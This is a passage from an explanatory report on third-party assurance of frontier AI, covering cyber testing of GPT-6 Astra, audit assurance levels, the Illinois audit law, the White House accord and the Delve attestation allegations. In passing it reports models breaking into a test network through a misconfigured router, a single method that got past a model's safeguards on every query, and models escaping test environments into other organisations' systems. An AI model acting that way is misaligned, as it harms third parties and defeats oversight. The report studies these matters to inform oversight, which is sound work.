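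A setup error also helped the models. AISI had misconfigured a router, which let a model disguise its connections as coming from inside the network. The model could then reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, a step the designers had meant to require. The test therefore doesn't show whether the models would have got through that outer layer.

Other conditions probably made the attack harder than it would be in many companies. The simulated network was small, with no employees to trick and no forgotten old systems, which are often the easiest way in. AISI also thinks that a better harness, a larger budget or a human guide could have improved the results. Because the test's limits bias the result in both directions, a reader can't correct for them by marking it down by a fixed amount.

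The test shows much less about the product OpenAI sells. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) cautions that the results do not reflect how the models perform in public use, when the safeguards are on. A customer who asked the public version to attack a network might get a refusal, or OpenAI might notice and close the account. Measuring how often the safeguards would stop such an attack requires a separate test. When AISI's experts ran such a test on GPT-5.5, an earlier model, they found a single method that got past the safeguards for every malicious query they tried. That finding doesn't show that Astra's safeguards are weak, but nobody should assume without evidence that they hold.

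Testing without safeguards is still useful because an attacker who stole the model could remove them. AISI wants to know what a capable attacker could do with the model, and the UK government needs this information to plan its defences, even though an ordinary customer learns little from the test about the risk of using the product.

AISI judged that the results support OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber capability. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can qualify by either finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems, or devising and carrying out new attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy is mainly relevant to the second criterion.

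Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* provides evidence closer to the first, because some of its challenges use real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones, and none of those in the top "Elite" category. Someone who read only the Zero Energy result might think the model can break into anything, while reading only Irregular's Elite result might lead them to underrate it.

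### What access, data and compute buy

AISI needed OpenAI's cooperation to test the models with their safeguards off. Evaluators often ask for deeper access, to a model's internal workings, but developers often resist because they fear losing trade secrets. Goyal, Cen and Ho studied how much difference this access makes and whether more data or computing power could make up for a lack of it.

Their "auditor" is a probe, a small neural network that they train to carry out one audit task. They vary three resources:

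- Access ranges from the model's final output, through the numerical scores behind that output, to the activity in its hidden layers (the stages of calculation between input and output).
- Data is the number of queries the auditor can put to the model.
- Compute is the size of the probe.

They try several probe designs for each combination, keep the best score, and then look for combinations that perform equally well. If an auditor with many queries and little access does as well as one with few queries and deep access, the two resources can substitute for each other.

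The first task is to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

gap = | average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B |

The researchers trained 1,650 small models with gaps of different sizes and measured how far off the probe's estimates were. Data and compute mattered more than access. This fits basic statistics. If a lending model approves 60% of men and 50% of women, an auditor who only counts approvals from 50 queries per group estimates the gap with a 95% margin of error of about 19 percentage points, too wide to show that a gap exists. With 5,000 queries per group, the margin falls to about 2 points.

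In the second task, the developer may be cheating by sending the auditor the model's response to a different input from the one requested. A lender could hide discrimination this way by answering a query about a woman with the model's decision on a similar man. Access to the model's internals was decisive in this task, and the early hidden layers helped most, probably because an approval looks the same for every applicant, while the layers closest to the input still carry details of the applicant.

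The third task is to tell whether a language model's reply is a lie. Goyal and colleagues used four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, from Mistral, Google's Gemma family, Meta's Llama family and Qwen. The auditor's access to a first hidden layer made the crucial difference, while more data and compute helped modestly. When the researchers tried the probes on kinds of lie absent from the training data, deeper access didn't always improve the results, but more compute still did.

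These results suggest that evaluators and developers could negotiate the number of queries as well as the type of access. A developer that won't reveal its model's internals could offer a bias auditor many more queries, and the auditor might lose little. That trade would be bad for an auditor who suspects the developer of manipulating the answers.

The study is less informative about tests like Zero Energy. None of the three tasks measures a dangerous capability, and the first two use very small models that the researchers built themselves. "Compute" here means a probe with at most 200,000 parameters, which has little to do with the resources needed to run an agent for 15 hours. The scores are also a lower limit on what an auditor could achieve, since a better method might score higher with the same resources. The study does offer a way to find out how much access an audit needs, which researchers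 could repeat for other tasks.

### Whether developers act on the findings

Testing is of limited use if nobody fixes what the testers find. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, Casper, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for public evidence of what happened after evaluations. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

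The researchers classed 211 of these findings as adverse, meaning that each was based on evidence, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described something that could be a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Of the adverse findings, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those 179 (86.0%), they found no publicly documented company response that was specific and proportionate.

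To meet the definition, the company must have described a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. A general statement that the company takes safety seriously wouldn't count.

Casper and colleagues also looked for effects on policy and found documented uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, about 19%. Only one of these cases involved binding action.

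Developers may have responded to some or all of the 86% of significant risks without saying so publicly. A company may fix a problem before release and never mention it, or announce a new safeguard without crediting the tester who showed it was necessary. It has little commercial reason to give that credit, and a detailed account of a security fix could help attackers. As mentioned earlier, Brundage and colleagues describe cases in which UK and US government testers found problems and the developers dealt with them before release. The share of findings that received no response could therefore be anywhere from zero to 86%, and public documents can't narrow that range much.

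The figure is still troubling because the public can't distinguish a company that quietly fixed a problem from one that did nothing. Even a documented response doesn't show that the fix worked unless somebody tested the model again. Casper and colleagues compare this situation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They argue that similar formal arrangements for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up could make developers' responses more consistent. In the meantime, a developer could make itself much more credible by listing each adverse finding with what it changed in response, or why it changed nothing.

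### Why "tested by" does not mean "approved by"

Approving a model takes a requirement to judge it against and the authority to reject it. A notified body under the EU AI Act has both, and must refuse a certificate if a system fails. METR and Apollo Research can publish worrying results, but they can't stop a release. METR has had to correct people who took it for an auditor. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR has not meant to claim "to have audited anything" or to be providing meaningful oversight or accountability. A proper audit of a developer would also state how much confidence it supports. Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels for this purpose.

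Tests by the US government may come closer to approval, but outsiders can't tell how close. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes a secret framework for evaluating which frontier models companies can release. After the group Protect Democracy went to court, the government handed over 132 pages of records, which revealed only a little of the framework. Unless the criteria become public, a customer who reads that the US government tested a model can't know what the model had to do to pass, or whether it could have failed.

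The Astra models show how misleading the words "tested by" could be. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release and found that, without its safeguards, the model broke into a hardened network every time. OpenAI made the decision to release it, and AISI published its results about two weeks after the launch. OpenAI could still truthfully write that AISI had tested the model before release, and many customers would find that reassuring.

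## Audits of the companies that build the most advanced models

A test like Zero Energy can show what a model can do, but not how the developer decided to release it or whether the company is running a riskier model internally. Finding that out requires an audit of the company. When Brundage and colleagues proposed such audits in January 2026, they wrote that frontier AI auditing as they define it did not yet exist. Since then, Illinois has passed a law that requires yearly audits from 2028, and six companies have told the White House that they will hire an external auditor by the end of 2026.

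In a frontier AI audit, as Brundage and colleagues use the term, outsiders rigorously check what a leading developer claims about safety and security, and also judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors need deep, secure access to information developers don't publish. "Frontier" here means general-purpose AI whose performance is no more than a year behind the best.

Under the definition, the auditor has two jobs. If a developer claims that its filters block requests for help with biological weapons, the auditor would first check whether they do, and then judge whether they meet the company's own policy, the law and the industry's best practice. The Illinois law and the White House agreement both focus on whether a company keeps its commitments, and neither clearly requires the auditor to judge whether those commitments are adequate.

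### Why audit the whole company

Brundage and colleagues worry about "abstraction errors", in which an auditor correctly assesses the part examined but misjudges the company's overall risk. A developer has many models at once, including unfinished versions, research models and versions adapted for particular customers. An auditor could correctly find that the public chatbot is well controlled and never learn of an internal agent with much wider permissions.

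The same model can also become riskier when the company changes the software around it, such as by adding a tool or loosening a filter. Parts that are safe separately may be unsafe together. For example, a model might refuse a harmful request in a chat but carry it out when other software splits the task into innocent-looking steps. Assessing the model alone can also overstate the risk, because strong controls can keep the risk from a worrying model low.

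A company may secure its public service well but leave its model weights exposed to theft. A thief could then run the model without the safeguards the auditor tested.

Brundage and colleagues therefore want the lead auditor to examine the company's models and systems, its computing hardware, and its governance, including how it makes decisions about safety. Hardware is included partly because training a large model takes a lot of computing power, so a company that can't account for how it used its machines may have trained a model the auditor doesn't know about. Examining governance helps the auditor decide how far to trust everything else, since a safety report is more credible if its writer was free to report bad news.

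Auditing a whole company is harder than auditing one model. Brundage and colleagues accept that some audits will cover a single system, as long as the auditor explains how that system relates to the rest of the company.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

An AI Assurance Level (AAL) describes how confident an auditor can be in the conclusions of an audit. The levels differ in what the auditor can see, how much the auditor takes on trust, and how long the audit lasts. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 when each level would be feasible.

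| Level | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | Duration | Feasible when? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions of one system, with some safeguards on or off; a few internal documents | Most of what the company states | A few weeks to a few months | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Partial access to the internals of key systems; safety documents, decision records and staff interviews | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | Months at least | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
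| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models; any process or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several years | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | All of this, plus tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections | Very little, even if the company tries to cheat | Continuous | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

The dates for the top two levels depend on large investments in methods that didn't exist yet.

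Suppose a developer says that its staff never use a new model internally until a safety team has tested it. At AAL-1, the auditor would read the policy, talk to a few key people and mostly accept the developer's written statement. This review might reveal an obvious gap, such as a policy that doesn't mention internal use.

At AAL-2, the auditor would take a sample of past models, compare the date of each model's safety tests with the date staff first used it, and repeat some of the tests. This could catch a careless company, but not one that had left a model off the list.

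At AAL-3, the auditor would follow training runs and releases as they happened and compare them with the company's total use of computing power, so a large hidden model should show up as unexplained use. At AAL-4, auditors would also consider that the company might have falsified those records. Several independent teams would check the hardware itself and visit without warning. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need this level of confidence to verify an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

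An assurance level indicates how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve, whether or not they favour the company. An auditor could conclude at AAL-3 that a developer's safeguards are very poor. So if a company announces that it has had an AAL-2 audit, readers still need to know what the auditor concluded. Brundage and colleagues expect most published conclusions to be favourable, because companies will have a chance to fix problems before publication.

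The paper also concedes that AAL-1 work wouldn't count as an audit under the standards of some other fields. It includes AAL-1 because such work provides better evidence than a company's assessment of itself. It recommends that all frontier developers start at AAL-1 and that the most advanced ones soon move to AAL-2.

The paper estimates that an audit would cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at the top two levels, but it stresses that these figures are very uncertain. For companies that spend billions on computing, the fee is probably a smaller obstacle than giving auditors access.

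Some of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that already assess AI developers or could be paid to, including METR, Apollo Research and AIUC. That is a reason for some caution about how much auditing they recommend, though they are also well placed to know what current assessments miss.

### Has any audit gone beyond AAL-1?

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that current audits reach AAL-1 at most. One of the few examples they gave of that level was METR's review of an Anthropic report on whether Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work.

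Access has improved since then. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announces that a METR team has started to receive "employee-like access" and will publish the results of its risk assessments. It also names the consultancy Accenture and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio as evaluators. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published a month earlier, explains that such access should let embedded evaluators observe a model's training, follow decisions about it and talk to employees, so that they can check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments.

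This access is much closer to AAL-2 than a few weeks of queries from outside. But AAL-2 also requires the auditor to work for months, base the conclusions mainly on direct evidence and repeat some of the company's own tests. METR's team had been in place for less than two months by early December, so it is too early to tell whether the work will meet these conditions. Anthropic hasn't assigned the work a level.

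The arrangement isn't an AAL-3 audit, which would take years and involve several accredited auditors and a separate body overseeing them. Employee-like access may also be narrower than it sounds, because most employees of a large company can't read the board's papers or open every model.

Funding is another difficulty, because AAL-3 requires that the payment come from someone other than the audited company. METR doesn't take payment for its evaluations, but Anthropic is paying Accenture. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Anthropic also acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

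OpenAI is also embedding external evaluators, according to The Business Index's *AI Safety Auditing Is Becoming Big Business* (2026). It seems that some companies now offer access beyond AAL-1, but that nobody has yet publicly shown that a completed audit reached AAL-2.

### Which developers must have an audit in Illinois

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. The audit requirement applies to a "large frontier developer", which has to pass two thresholds.

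The first is computing power. The company must have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training:

Original training: 9 × 10^25 operations

Later reinforcement learning: 2 × 10^25 operations

Total: 1.1 × 10^26 operations

Neither stage of training in this invented example would pass the threshold alone, but the model does.

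The second threshold is gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, including the revenue of the company's affiliates. A small laboratory that belongs to a very large corporation can therefore count as a large frontier developer. An independent start-up with $400 million in revenue would not need an audit, however powerful its model, because it would fall below the threshold.

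A developer must retain an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. For example, if a company with a large enough model first earns more than $500 million in 2028, it qualifies at the start of 2029 and its duty begins on 1 April.

The law sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports may not appear until well into 2028 or later. Until then, the lack of an Illinois audit report doesn't show whether a developer is complying.

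### What the auditor examines

Law firms have described what the audit covers in different ways. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, write that a third party must audit developers' "compliance annually", which could mean compliance with the whole Act. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* likewise refers to "compliance audits". Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from developers' own documentation to "independent verification", which a reader could take to mean that the auditor verifies that the models are safe.

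The statute settles the question. The auditor examines "compliance with the requirements of this Section", and the section is number 10, on frontier AI frameworks. A framework is a developer's written plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Section 10 requires a large frontier developer to:

- write a framework, publish it, put it into practice and comply with it;
- review the framework every year, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days;
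- publish a transparency report with each new model, including a summary of its risk assessments;
- regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally;
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework.

Other duties are outside the audit. Section 15 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, and section 20 protects whistleblowers. A company could break either rule and still receive a clean audit report. However, the framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to incidents, and if the company promises there to report them within 72 hours, the auditor would have to check that promise.

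The law also defines catastrophe narrowly. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. A chatbot that made thousands of people emotionally dependent on it would fall outside this definition, although Brundage and colleagues would want an auditor to examine it.

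### Following a framework and having a good one

A company can follow its framework faithfully even if the limits in it are lax, as with the procedures behind an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Section 10 lists ten topics that the framework must address, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could become dangerous, but the developer sets those thresholds.

Two developers with similar models could set different thresholds for adding safeguards. One might add them when a model can give a biology student useful help with a weapon, and the other only when a model can guide a complete beginner through the whole process. Both comply if they follow their own written policies, even though the second has accepted far more risk. A developer could also loosen its threshold halfway through the year. The auditor would check that it published the change and gave a justification, but the law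 doesn't require the justification to be convincing.

In most of the audit report, the auditor says whether the developer has "substantially complied", explains any material deviations and recommends better ways to ensure compliance. The law doesn't require recommendations on making the framework stricter.

Two provisions make the audit more substantive. The first calls for a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible have real authority. An auditor could report, for example, that the head of safety had no power to delay a release.

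The second is the ban on misleading statements, also in section 10. If a developer announces that its safeguards make an attack very unlikely, but its own tests show that they usually fail, the auditor has grounds to report a violation. The ban doesn't cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, so it applies more readily to a company that hides bad results than to one with weak tests.

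One reason to limit the audit in this way is that experts still disagree about where the thresholds should be, and a law that fixed them in 2026 could soon be out of date. Another is that an auditor can usually tell from records whether a company kept a promise, but would have to rely much more on opinion to decide whether the promise was strict enough. Published frameworks also let outsiders debate the thresholds. A critic could reply that limiting the audit gives developers a reason to promise less, because a vague framework is easier to comply with.

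### Who can be the auditor, and what the auditor can see

The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have shown competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The law doesn't require accreditation or specify a standard, so an accounting firm that hires a few specialists or a research organisation that learns to audit might qualify.

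Under the Illinois Act, the developer can't retain an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. It may pay for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the result. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether the ban covers a firm that also earns large consulting fees from the developer. The developer also chooses the auditor, and the law doesn't stop it from switching to a more lenient one the next year.

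Auditors must have access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. To protect its secrets, the developer may require them to read documents on its premises and restrict copying or even note-taking. The access clause doesn't expressly mention interviewing staff or testing models. A thorough auditor could argue that the job is impossible without them, but others might do little more than read documents. The law also doesn't specify an assurance level, so audits could range in depth from something like AAL-1 to AAL-2 or beyond.

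The auditor has to describe the methods and the kinds of information reviewed, list the people involved, disclose their conflicts of interest and sign the report. These details let readers judge how deep the audit went, unless the developer redacts too many of them.

### What the public sees, and the penalties

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy on its website. It sends the redacted copy to the state's attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security.

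Developers may redact what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it. The state can ask for access to the report, but the developer may apply the same redactions, so officials may know no more than the public does unless they get the full text some other way. The developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterwards.

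A developer that skips the audit, fails to publish a required document or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. For the smallest company that the law covers, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a single AAL-2 audit costs about the same amount, so a company that considered only the first fine could find that skipping the audit costs no more than getting one. The higher penalty for repeat violations and the bad publicity make skipping it less attractive.

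An unfavourable report carries no automatic penalty, but the attorney general could use it as evidence in a case, since breaking the framework is itself a violation. This gives the law some force, but also gives developers a reason to prefer an auditor who finds few problems.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA signed a two-page agreement on the safety of frontier models. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Press reports give it two names. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's preferred term for AI. According to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, its title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier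 Responsibilities".

The companies agreed to set up four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how well aligned it is, during training and after deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
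3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The mention of hacking follows recent disclosures by AI companies. Mascellino reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models got from test environments into other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed tests in which models reached beyond the test environment.

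The layers resemble how banks and other large companies organise their controls, where one group runs the controls, a second checks them and an outsider reviews both. Sending the outsider's findings to a board committee is useful because it means managers who want to release a model aren't the only people who read them.

Under the third layer, as the Free Press Journal quotes it, the outside auditor or evaluator has to assess only whether the controls are "operating as intended". Suppose a company records every connection that a model makes from a test environment to the internet, and somebody reviews the list once a week. If the list is complete and the reviews take place, the control is operating as intended, even though a model could attack another company on Monday and go unnoticed until Friday. As in Illinois, an auditor might point this out but doesn't have to.

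The phrase "auditor or evaluator" is also broad. The companies agreed to an assessment of the controls, but an evaluator might test a model's hacking skills and never look at them. The text also doesn't define independence.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed that it may eventually make sense to put the measures into law. For now, nobody could take a company to court for breaking the accord, but the company would risk embarrassment and the president's displeasure, which may matter a lot to companies that depend on government contracts and export decisions.

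### The December deadlines

The September text had no dates. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed on some dates in early December with the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force. SpaceX, which owns xAI, now appears on the list in its place.

| What each company has promised | By when |
|---|---|
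| An auditor from outside the company, hired but not necessarily at work | 31 December 2026 |
| A team of its own staff to keep watch on the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| A public plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Minimum standards of its own for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent directors (a goal, not a firm promise) | 31 January 2027 |

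The auditor has no deadline for doing the work. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, meet the hiring deadline and have no findings for another year. In January 2027, several companies will therefore be able to say truthfully that they have appointed an external auditor, but this will not mean that anyone has audited them.

The deadlines are also in a slightly odd order. The companies will hire their auditors a month before they have to set minimum standards for the controls the auditors will assess. This could help if the auditors get to comment on drafts, but it could also compromise the auditors, since those who helped write a standard will find it harder to criticise later.

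Of the signatories, Anthropic has most clearly named outsiders so far. In its October update, it mentions the accord alongside its work with METR, SecureBio and Accenture, but it calls these organizations evaluators and doesn't identify any of them as the auditor it has now promised to hire. It is less clear whom the other five companies have chosen.

The five questions from the first section show how much the accord leaves open compared with the Illinois law:

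| Question | Illinois audit | Assessment under the accord |
|---|---|---|
| What object? | Compliance with section 10 of the Act | The company's controls, monitoring and detection |
| Which criteria? | Section 10 and the developer's own framework | Whether the controls operate as intended |
| Who does it? | A competent third party, with no financial interest either way | An "independent external auditor or evaluator" |
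| What access and evidence? | All materials reasonably necessary, described in the report | Not specified |
| What date or period? | Yearly, from 2028 at the earliest | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026, with no date for findings |

The accord has the advantage of starting a year earlier. If its auditors do serious work in 2027 and the companies publish it, the first Illinois auditors will have examples to learn from.

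### Proposals in other states and in Congress

California's legislature tried to require yearly third-party audits before Illinois did, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed its 2024 bill, SB 1047. A later bill, SB 813, took a voluntary approach. As introduced in 2025, it would have had the state designate private organisations to certify how developers manage risk, and would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. That protection would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, and the private organisations would have had a commercial reason to grant it. The bill has not become law.

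Representative Lori Trahan has proposed a FRONTIER Act in Congress. The July text (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026) defines catastrophic risk in almost the same words as the Illinois law, and Trahan has since revised the bill. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes it as one of three major federal proposals, none of which had become law by early December. All three would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, avoiding the problem of developers choosing and paying their own auditors.

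None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so the Illinois audit could continue alongside them. If a federal law, regulation or guidance document requires equivalent audits and incident reports, Illinois can designate it, and a developer can then comply with the state law by meeting the federal rules. The White House accord doesn't seem to qualify, because it doesn't require anything.

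## How to check whether an attestation can be relied on

Before relying on an attestation, a buyer should get the document itself, look up its issuer, compare its scope with the product in use, read the exceptions and exclusions, check the dates, and look for conflicts of interest. It helps to look up the issuer before studying the scope, because the certifier may not exist. The main example here is Delve, an American start-up that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 audits. An anonymous whistleblower has accused it of faking much of the work.

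### The allegations against Delve

Delve's software gathers the records an auditor needs, and the company promises results in days rather than months. In March 2026, someone at one of Delve's clients published an accusation under a pseudonym, using a leaked spreadsheet of clients' reports. *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) alleges that the company wrote the auditors' conclusions itself, that audit firms signed them without real testing, and that the company gave its clients invented evidence, such as minutes of board meetings that never took place.

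IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), an article from a cybersecurity research company, describes an analysis of the leaked reports in which 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports contained nearly identical wording, including the same grammatical errors. All 259 Type II reports had the same auditor's conclusions, with the same word missing from one sentence.

Delve denies the allegations. It told reporters that it is an "automation platform" and doesn't issue reports, according to The American Bazaar, a news site. It also said that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions and clients can choose their own auditor or one from Delve's network. Delve describes the allegedly fake evidence as templates, and Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that it also attributes the similar wording to templates.

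The identical wording is weaker evidence than it seems, because accountants use standard language in their opinions and a template would copy its mistakes into every report. DeepDelver's more serious allegation is that Delve produced test results and conclusions before any independent review. A template can't explain a finding that a particular company's controls worked. This could still be innocent if the results were placeholders that the auditors replaced after doing their own tests. The auditors' working papers would show whether they did, but audit firms don't normally publish these.

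DeepDelver posted links to the spreadsheet and reports, so others can check the comparison of the texts. The rest is harder to check because DeepDelver is anonymous. DeepDelver also admits that their own company adopted security policies it knew were inaccurate.

*SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (Chio, 2026) noted that the allegations were still unproven on 21 May 2026. In early December, it was not easy to locate a finding by a court, regulator or professional body, though one may exist. Several clients said they were moving to Delve's rivals, and Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve left Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed it. These events show a loss of confidence, but they don't settle whether the allegations are true.

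### Get the document itself

A badge or a trust page is the company's own statement, even if it mentions an auditor, so a buyer should ask for the full SOC 2 report, or for the ISO certificate with its statement of applicability. Anyone can edit a PDF, so if a lot depends on the document, it is worth asking the issuer to confirm it, using contact details from the issuer's website.

This check fails if the company will share only a badge or a summary, even under a confidentiality agreement, or if the "report" is only a letter about an audit still under way.

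DeepDelver says that Delve let the author's company publish a complete trust page before it had done any compliance work. The page listed a penetration test and data recovery exercises that never happened, and more than half of the listed measures were allegedly not in place. If that is true, a buyer could have found out quite easily by picking five measures at random and asking for evidence of each:

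Chance that all five are real, if half the list is false = 0.5^5 ≈ 3%

Chance that all five are real, if a tenth of the list is false = 0.9^5 ≈ 59%

Five questions are enough to expose a mostly invented trust page, but they will often miss a few false claims on an otherwise accurate one. IANS recommends that companies do a similar spot check of five to ten controls on their own trust pages.

### Look up the issuer in a public register

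In the United States, state boards of accountancy license the firms that sign SOC 2 reports, and anyone can look up a licence online. One lookup tool is CPAverify, from the state boards' national association, NASBA. The Securities and Exchange Commission also uses it (NASBA, *State Board Collaboration with Federal Agencies*).

Accountancy boards also publish disciplinary actions. An entry isn't always a reason to reject a report, so a buyer should read the order to see what it concerned. The Washington State Board of Accountancy's *Actions against credentialed entities*, for example, lists Ernst & Young, one of the world's largest accounting firms. The Minnesota Board of Accountancy warns that names on its list may resemble those of people and firms it has not disciplined.

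A buyer can also ask for the result of the firm's last peer review, in which other accountants examine a sample of its work. Delaware requires firms that do this kind of work to complete one every three years to renew their licences, according to the Delaware Division of Professional Regulation's *Peer Review Program Information*. The AICPA explains that if the firm carries out SOC 2 examinations, the reviewer has to include them in the sample.

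A reader can check an ISO certificate in the directory of the accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain. The certifier's entry should include the standard named on the certificate. The check fails if the certifier has no entry, if its accreditation has lapsed, or if it is accredited only for information security and the certificate is for AI management.

A licence check might not have helped in the Delve case. DeepDelver alleges that auditors Delve presented as US-based were really firms in India using American shell companies. Delve calls the firms in its network independent, accredited and established. Accountants in India can do good work, and a firm with little more than an American mailing address could still hold a valid licence, so checking the licence can't show who did the testing.

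IANS suggests asking how many clients the auditor takes on each year. Suppose a firm with five accountants issues 1,000 reports a year, and each accountant works 1,800 hours. That leaves nine hours for each report, including the writing, which is hardly enough time to understand a company's systems and test dozens of controls.

### Compare the scope with the product in use

The attestation's scope should include the version or plan of the product that the buyer will use and the company that provides it. An attestation fails this check if, for example, it covers only the enterprise service and the buyer has the free one, or if it leaves out a new AI feature.

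The report's description of the system should also match the product. In the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, Sean Linton, who chairs a professional working group on SOC 2, advises companies to ask whether the report they have paid for is tailored to the system. Chio writes that the leaked Delve reports allegedly contained the same nonsensical descriptions, with only the company's name and logo changed. A buyer who knew the product might have noticed that the description made no sense, even without seeing another report.

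An assessor may have examined the AI model but not the system around it. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed 58 documents on AI audits that consider how a system's parts work together or how it fits into its surroundings. Even in this group, the review found assessors confusing the model with the system. For instance, DeGrave and colleagues claimed to audit systems that identify skin cancer but measured only how well the models performed. A hospital could get bad results with an excellent model if other software garbles the patient records before the model receives them.

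At most two of these 58 documents (fewer than 5%) refer to an established standard or certification, and most of the audits have no external, independent auditor. The 5% figure may not hold for AI audits in general, because the review searched databases in November 2024, before AIUC-1 and ISO/IEC 42006 existed, and left out ISO's own standards. Almost two-thirds of the documents also propose a method rather than apply one. The documents list 33 different qualities to assess, from accuracy to trust, so a buyer who is shown an "AI audit" has to ask which ones the auditor chose and how the auditor measured them.

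A reader can also check whether the assessor examined both how the company built the system and how well it works. The assurance method developed by Kim and colleagues scores process and outcome separately. For example, it gives two scores for whether a tool suits an organisation. The process score depends on whether the team studied how people do the task today, and the outcome score depends on whether the finished tool fits into their work. Separate scores are useful because a careful team can still build a tool that nobody can use. ISO/IEC 42001 certification is mainly evidence about process, while a test like Zero Energy is evidence about outcomes.

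An assessment can match the product exactly and still miss the harms that matter. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, warns that a badly designed system of assessments could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is New York City's law on hiring tools, whose scope seems too narrow to have changed employers' practices much. Buyers can guard against this by listing the harms they are worried about before they open the report. A school buying a tutoring chatbot might list wrong answers, disturbing conversations and leaks of pupils' data, and then find that the report covers only the leaks.

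### Read the exceptions and exclusions

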